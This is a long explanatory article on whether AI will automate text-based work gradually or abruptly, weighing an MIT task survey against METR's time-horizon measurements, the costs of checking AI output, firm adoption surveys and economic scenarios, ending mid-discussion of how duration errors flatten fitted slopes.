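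In Thompson's seashore comparison, people stand at different depths, so they can see who needs to move first and where the dry sand is. Workers have less to guide them, because in the survey nearly everyone who does text-based work is similarly exposed to AI. Thompson told the Brookings audience that AI can do less of the physical work. Otherwise Thompson expects the effects to be "pretty even across the income distribution", with winners and losers within each broad group of occupations.

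Advance notice is most useful to workers who can move to safer work, but the second conclusion is that other text-based work is seldom safer. Retraining an office worker for a different office job may take longer than the new job's advantage lasts. The more promising use of the time is to change how people work within their current occupations, which Mertens expects to happen. Mertens told Murray that many jobs include tasks language models cannot do, so work is more likely to be "reorganized between humans and AI" than to disappear.

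Gradual progress also does not spread the harm evenly between places. At the Brookings event, Thompson worried most about cities and regions that depend on a single service, such as answering customers' questions in English. A city where most people do the same job has far fewer options for moving them into other work than a large economy does, even if it sees the change coming. In April, Mertens and colleagues themselves warned that gradual change is "not inherently protective", and at eight to ten points a year, the time to prepare is years, not decades.

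## The case that AI masters long tasks abruptly

Mertens and colleagues found gradual progress in written answers of at most 700 words. METR tests AI on software and research projects, in which a model can run code and use other tools over many steps. AI goes from failing to succeeding at long tasks much faster on these projects. The MIT team, not METR, calls this pattern a "crashing wave." METR claims that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing exponentially.

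### Small gains in reliability

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish the task with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The table shows the probability at other levels of reliability.

| Reliability per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
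| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Increasing an AI's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its success rate on a 693-step job from 0.1 to 50 percent, though the improvement would be hard to notice in any single step.

The argument is older than METR's measurements. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues applied it to language models solving problems such as multiplying long numbers, and argued that accuracy can fall rapidly as problems get more complex.

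The arithmetic assumes that a model never repairs a mistake. Current systems can read an error message and try again, and METR's researchers credit much of the progress to this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted 63 failed attempts by two OpenAI models by cause. In 12 of its 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it was failing at harder tasks. By the same arithmetic, a model that repairs nine mistakes in ten can finish tasks ten times as long, just as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

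### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. It does not measure how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

Kwa and colleagues measured the length of a task by how long it takes people. They assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster (eight hours). Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks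 without a timed attempt, the researchers estimated the length.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results automatically. Where a task had a range of possible scores, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50 percent.

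In the 2025 paper, models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a one-hour horizon has these success rates:

| Task duration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

A task must also be a coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem and errors compound.

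Compounding error can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. When METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Some tasks evidently contain something that a given model can't do, even over many attempts.

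This finding supports the case for abrupt change in another way, because a model that always fails at a task may have a successor that nearly always succeeds. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded every time. On another task the success rate rose from 0 to 83 percent, and on a third it stayed at 0. METR listed these tasks while investigating an unusually large improvement, so they are not a typical sample. But they show that the sudden change a worker might fear can happen from one release to the next, which the MIT survey could not detect.

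### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. In January 2026, METR replaced these estimates with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228 tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days |
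| Time Horizon 1.1, with older estimates for the earliest models | Since 2019 | 196 days | – |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

Horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold a year, and those that double every 89 days grow about seventeenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put the growth at roughly tenfold a year. On the curve in the previous table, success on five-hour tasks would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about 32 months at the original pace, but in 20 months at the pace since 2023. The frontier models in the MIT study would gain 13 to 17 points in those 20 months.

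Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 were estimated at eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the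 length of the longest one. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

When METR added the next big model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the test's tasks. The chart could therefore no longer separate a very capable model from an even better one. METR had also reported in April that, on the coding benchmark MirrorCode, AI had completed some tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

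In METR's latest results, published on November 20, 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast progress that had also become harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not about every four as Faisal wrote. The four-month figure matches the later trend since 2023.

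This trend is easy to underestimate. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November results are near the top of Cotra's range, although they come from a different set of tasks.

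### How *AI 2027* uses the trend

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and so speeds up its own development. The group called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Its forecasting model uses the trend in that measure to estimate when AI could do an AI company's coding without people.

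In this scenario, time horizons grow faster than exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One reason to expect this eventually is that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon with a fixed doubling time always stays finite.

A simple calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year takes about 5.6 doublings. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, this would take 20 months. It would take 16 months if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, and 26 months if each took 10 percent more. These results are fairly close, but the gap soon widens. After 36 months, the horizon becomes infinite in the accelerating case, compared with only about 20 working years in the steady case.

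In a January 2026 note published by METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's model. Changing the one parameter that governs acceleration can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and the author says there is little data on the parameter's value. METR's measurements support rapid growth up to now, but the earliest predicted dates depend on an assumption about how that growth will change.

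Early results were behind the accelerating curve. tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*, and a reader replied that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Even Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of only a little over an hour in METR's March 2026 analysis. Some observers have since changed their minds about the timetable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's November assessment of Anthropic as a sign that events were several months ahead of the scenario.

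Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as those the companies observed. Horizons that others had extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, since Naam criticizes extrapolations from them. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, though four months is a short period.

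### Small samples

*Against the METR graph* is one of several critiques of how much weight people put on METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original version had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it for such contests. In the January note, the author concedes that the small number of tasks was adequate at first but was becoming a problem. The author also admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half.

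Errors in the human times also affect the models' horizons. METR's March analysis found that 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in such data are probably overestimates, and correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by around 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0 to 60 percent. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

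In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate. Only an error that gets worse as tasks get longer would distort the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

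Making a task ten times longer may also not add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.6 minutes in late 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so part of the rapid growth between them was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. But growth stayed fast afterward, with the horizon doubling about every three months in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, or about every five if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval.

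### Unrealistic tasks

The more serious complaint is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR acknowledges this and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. It also reported in a January note that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

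How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the work well between 7 and 24 minutes.

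Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress is slower on realistic work. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or its environment changes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is the best evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy problems, though it is limited because even the messier tasks came from METR's collection and could still be scored by software.

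The November update also included open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train their models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so fast progress on those problems may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

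METR's way of choosing tasks could also make progress look more abrupt than it is. According to the January note, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Models will therefore go from failing to succeeding at many of these tasks soon after METR builds them. A random sample of work would also include tasks that models mastered long ago and tasks they won't master for a long time.

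Finally, most of the argument for abrupt change concerns a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for much paid work. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. If errors compounded at a constant rate, a model that completed 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR can't check this, because measuring a 99 percent horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

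## The case that capable AI will change jobs slowly

Mertens and colleagues disagree with METR about how AI's abilities grow, but both measure what models can do. Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict from such measurements when firms will hand over the work. A firm first has to fit the AI to its business, check the answers and correct the mistakes, and all of this still has to cost less than paying a person. Thompson, the MIT study's senior author, also makes this argument. It is consistent with the study's projections, because AI could get better at nearly all text-based work while firms take years to adopt it.

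### From a working model to changed work

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the case for slow adaptation at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) applies "AI as normal technology", a framework he developed with Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy as earlier technologies did, though they compare its importance with that of the industrial revolution. A technology must be invented and then turned into useful products, and people and organizations then need time to adopt those products and adapt to them.

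Electricity is the usual example. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan concludes that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan names one exception to the framework, a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect it to make people redundant overnight. Narayanan does expect jobs to become radically different and workers to have to adapt a lot, with AI software engineers and researchers among the first.

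The comparison with electricity has a weakness. Factories needed wiring, motors and often new buildings, whereas a new language model can reach every office with an internet connection on the day of its release. People still need time to change procedures, decide who answers for a mistake and learn where the model can be trusted. Much of this delay is due to the harm that errors can cause.

### What checking costs

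Suppose a person does a task for $50. An AI model does it for $1, and someone checks the answer for $10 and always notices a failure. A person then redoes each failed task for the usual $50. If the model's success rate is *p*, the average cost in dollars is

1 + 10 + 50 × (1 − p)

This is less than $50 whenever the success rate is above 22 percent. Now suppose the firm skips the check, and every failure costs it $1,000 in refunds and lost business. The average cost becomes

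1 + 1,000 × (1 − p)

and AI is cheaper than the person only above about 95 percent.

| Success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | $50.00 | $781.00 |
| 60% | $31.00 | $401.00 |
| 90% | $16.00 | $101.00 |
| 95% | $13.50 | $51.00 |
| 99% | $11.50 | $11.00 |
| 99.9% | $11.05 | $2.00 |

At a success rate of 70 percent, about what frontier models reached on hour-and-a-half tasks in the MIT study, a firm with these costs would use AI and check every answer. It would still pay people $25 per task, half of what it paid before. As long as the firm checked everything, the checking alone would preserve a fifth of the human work, however good the model became. The firm would keep checking even above 95 percent, because checking answers is cheaper than using them unchecked until the success rate reaches about 98.9 percent.

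Cheaper models would hardly change this. If the AI were free, the break-even success rate with checking would fall only from 22 to 20 percent. The cost of checking matters far more. Where checking means redoing the work, as with the restaurant bill, the check costs as much as the task, so AI never saves money. In other work, a failed answer is still a useful draft. If fixing one costs $25 instead of $50, AI with checking costs at most $36 and saves money even when every answer needs fixing.

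In their November article, Thompson and Saccocio argue that firms have to work out where they can trust AI, and pay people to review its output or do the remaining work. They think the move from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, and advise managers to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction.

The same arithmetic shows how a slow change could end quickly. When the success rate passes 98.9 percent, the cheapest policy switches from checking every answer to checking none, and the remaining fifth of the human work disappears, even if the model has improved only gradually. Firms would switch at different times because the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Checking stops saving money at a success rate of 80 percent if a mistake costs $100, and at 99.9 percent if it costs $10,000.

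### The last mile

A firm may have to adapt a general AI system to its own products, data and procedures before it can save anything on each task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls the expense of adapting the system the "last mile problem" and summarizes a study that measured it for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 tasks in American businesses outside farming that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building such a system and running it for five years. They then compared that cost with what firms of different sizes paid workers to do each task. Only 23 percent of the pay for these tasks went to work that would have cost less to automate.

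The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera system could save around $14,000 a year. The study's standard engineering costs are $1,765,000 to install a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. At the study's 5 percent discount rate, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover those costs in five years, not counting data or computing. A "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing and a small engineering team, would still require about 55 bakers.

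Across the economy, the bare-bones assumptions raise the share of vision work worth automating from 23 to 49 percent. Falling prices have a limited effect because the savings are spread over many small tasks in many firms. If systems became 10 percent cheaper every year, less than half of vision work would be worth automating by 2042. If they became 50 percent cheaper every year, half would be worth automating in 2026. Even at that rate, automation in the peak years would remove 6 to 8 percent of the pay for vision tasks annually. By comparison, 11 percent of private-sector jobs disappeared each year from 2017 to 2019 for all reasons.

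These figures do not apply directly to language models. Thompson and Saccocio acknowledge that a general-purpose model, priced by how much text it processes, is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system. The bakery's owner can ask a chatbot to draft a supplier contract without hiring an engineer.

The study also estimates that 88 percent of the pay would be worth automating if one vision system could serve every firm in the country. That may be the closer comparison for language models, which already come close to this arrangement. Svanberg and colleagues still expect many language tasks to need customization, for instance to supply details of a firm's products, but they don't say how many. They also doubt that many firms would quickly join one shared system, since companies resist change and guard their data.

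*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, allows for systems that do only part of a task. In its model, each firm chooses how accurate a vision system to pay for. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest choice is often a system that does part of the work and leaves the rest to people. When each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

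Li and colleagues therefore expect collaboration between people and AI to last rather than lead to full automation. But they find that when all firms can share a system, those that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. Their case for lasting collaboration is strongest where an off-the-shelf language model isn't good enough and each firm needs its own system.

### Why automation can raise or lower wages

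Even when a firm hands a task to AI, the job usually survives in another form. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI might chart a patient's vital signs, order supplies, and help draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe the patient. The nurse has more time for the rest of the job and may gain a new task, such as reviewing care plans that AI proposes.

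Whether the employer needs fewer people depends on demand. If AI does half the work of ten bookkeepers, five can do what ten did before. If lower prices then double the bookkeeping customers want, the employer still needs all ten.

The effect on wages depends on whether AI automates the easy or the expert tasks in a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that expert tasks pay more because few people can do them, and that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Under these assumptions, automating the easy tasks leaves a harder job that fewer people are qualified to do, so wages rise and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks has the opposite effect, raising employment and lowering wages, because more people can then do the job.

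Their leading example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, while inventory clerks were left with counting, weighing and stocking after computers took over work such as checking stock against specifications.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
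|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Proofreaders' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by almost a third, and taxi drivers' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled. Thompson and Saccocio write that software raised proofreaders' expertise and pay by taking over routine checking, while satellite navigation reduced those of taxi drivers. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and scored a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialized words.

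*Expertise* mentions that the decline in accounting clerks may also have happened because productivity rose faster than demand for their work. The theory also applies only if some tasks remain for people. Computers left both kinds of clerk with plenty to do, but an AI that could do nearly everything in an occupation would not. Within those limits, *Expertise* explains why a success rate cannot predict pay. A model that can do 70 percent of an occupation's text-based tasks could make the job more or less valuable, depending on whether it can do the hard ones.

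### How many firms use AI

Surveys from the past year put the share of firms using AI anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds, largely because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share was 19.8 percent in early May, ranging from about 14 percent in retail to 39.7 percent in the information sector. By the start of October it had reached 24.6 percent, up from 17.3 percent the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Census data.

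Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question changed. The Bureau used to ask only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that this change alone raised the figure from about 10 to about 18 percent.

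Small firms lower the average rate of AI use. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent were using AI in the October data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 percent of firms said they used AI. The gap exists partly because big firms employ more people and partly because some workers use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

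The higher estimates come from other samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September. That figure apparently comes from the spending records of Ramp, a payments company whose customers are not a random sample of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

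The argument for slow change depends more on how deeply AI is used than on how many use it, and use is still shallow. Executives in the four-country survey averaged an hour and a half of AI use a week. In the Census Bureau's special survey of November 2025 to January 2026, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in at most three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of users relied on it only to assist with tasks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Given the cost example, one would expect such limited use of models that are usually but not reliably right.

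### What has happened to employment

In the same Census survey, 95.7 percent of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier. These percentages are probably shares of the firms that use AI, not of all firms, because 5.4 percent reported a change in the earlier round, when only about 5 percent of all firms used AI.

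Yotzov and colleagues found a similar result over a longer period. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

Both surveys depend on managers knowing what AI did to their headcount, and both count firms rather than jobs, so large cuts at a few big employers would barely affect the results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in reorganizing around it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those two factors, it found no significant link between cuts and workers' own use of AI for their tasks. These are correlations, but they fit Narayanan's point that the big effects follow reorganization.

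The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. They adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't explain the gap by itself. They could not rule out every other reason for hiring fewer beginners in these occupations.

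In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

The American and Danish results may both be right. Employers can cut back by not replacing people who leave, which hurts applicants for first jobs long before it affects a firm's total headcount or the pay of existing employees. A survey of total employment would therefore be slow to detect it. Both studies predate the most capable current models, so neither shows how employers are responding to them.

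### How adoption could be fast

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that labor-market data would show little change if AI's effects were going to stay small, but also if they were about to become large. They work out what would have to be true in each case, but attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI models.

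In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Workers who lose such a job have to look for other work, mostly outside these occupations, which takes time. The first six rows of the table are assumptions, except the third, which is the product of the first two. The remaining rows are results.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
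|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
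| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios lie so far apart because the assumptions multiply. To a first approximation, AI raises the economy's overall productivity by

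0.6 × (share within reach) × (share used) × (gain per task)

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers and the gain is a natural logarithm, 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one. This gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario and 14 percent for the extreme one, close to the full model's 0.7 and 13.4. None of the three factors is more than three times as large in the extreme scenario, but together they make the effect twenty times as large.

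The formula also shows how limited use could slow change, even if AI is very capable. Suppose AI could do half of all work, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of that work, as in the modest one. AI would then do 10 percent of all work, less than in the substantial scenario. High success rates of the kind Mertens and colleagues project would increase the share of work AI could do, but could not by themselves produce the extreme scenario.

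To reach the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, or 2.4-fold a year. The share of American firms using AI grew about 1.4-fold in the eleven months to October. This count understates the spread of AI, since a firm counts once whether it uses AI for one task or a hundred. Korinek and colleagues point out that people have taken up language models much faster than earlier technologies, and even the extreme scenario's 60 percent is lower than that pace would suggest.

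Much of the case for fast adoption is that language models, unlike custom vision systems, cost little to try, and workers can start using them without waiting for a company project. Checking may also get cheaper if AI systems become good at finding each other's mistakes. In the earlier example, a reliable check that cost $1 instead of $10 would lower the break-even success rate from 22 to 4 percent and remove most of the work that checking leaves for people.

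The model's simplifications bias its results in both directions. It leaves out capable robots and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, and it assumes that people who change occupation earn the going wage in the new one immediately. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what can already be seen in the data.

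Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Narayanan also allows self-improvement as the exception to the slow pattern, but the two sides differ on how much it would change outside the laboratory. Labor market data may not resolve this soon, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek, however, told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities grow and how quickly firms adopt them.

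## Why the two studies find different curves

The disagreement about waves and tides depends on how steeply AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a duration slope of −0.27 in their own survey, and −1.08 when they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data. If a model succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of a given length, it would succeed on 53 percent of tasks ten times as long at the first slope, and on 34 percent at the second.

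The MIT team mentions its refit of METR's data only briefly, but published time horizons provide a separate check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, found that models' 80 percent time horizons were about five times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. Going from 50 to 80 percent success raises the log-odds by 1.39, and the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so a typical single model has a slope of about −1.39 / 0.70 = −2. The refit is probably shallower because it fits one curve to weak and strong models together, and averaging steep curves centered on different task lengths gives a shallower one.

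### Very short tasks and mixed models

METR's collection includes tasks that take a person a few seconds, while O*NET has no tasks that trivial. Models' near-certain success on those tasks might make METR's curve steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

For the most capable models, very short tasks can instead flatten the curve, because the models occasionally fail them. In its March analysis, METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The curve became steeper: the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

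Fithian found that METR's tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. That can't explain the survey's shallow slope either, because about nine in ten of the survey's tasks take at least half an hour.

If combining models had flattened the survey's curve, each model's own curve would be much steeper than the overall one. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and found that few were. Even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. The gap between the studies for individual models, roughly −0.27 against −2, is therefore wider than the gap between the two headline numbers.

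### Errors in the reported durations

Random errors in task durations flatten a curve. They put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa, so the two groups' success rates look more alike than they are.

METR timed people on most of its tasks, although METR (2026) relied mostly on estimates for the longest ones. Every duration in the MIT survey is a grader's estimate, because nobody did the tasks. There is no outside record to check these estimates against, because O*NET and other public datasets don't give the time for a single instance of a task (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, 2026).

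Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether errors in the reported durations could explain the gap. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, multiplied the durations by random errors, and increased the errors until the fitted slope fell to −0.27. This required a median error of a factor of 5.5, meaning half of the durations would be off by more than that. They call errors that large implausible, but accept that smaller ones may have flattened their curve somewhat.

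The simulation overstates how large the errors need to be, because it adds them to durations that already contain the participants' own errors. If some of the variation in the reported durations is error, the true durations vary less, and smaller errors can hide a steep slope. The published figures allow a rough calculation, which neither team has published:

fitted slope ≈ true slope × (1 − error variance / variance of reported durations)

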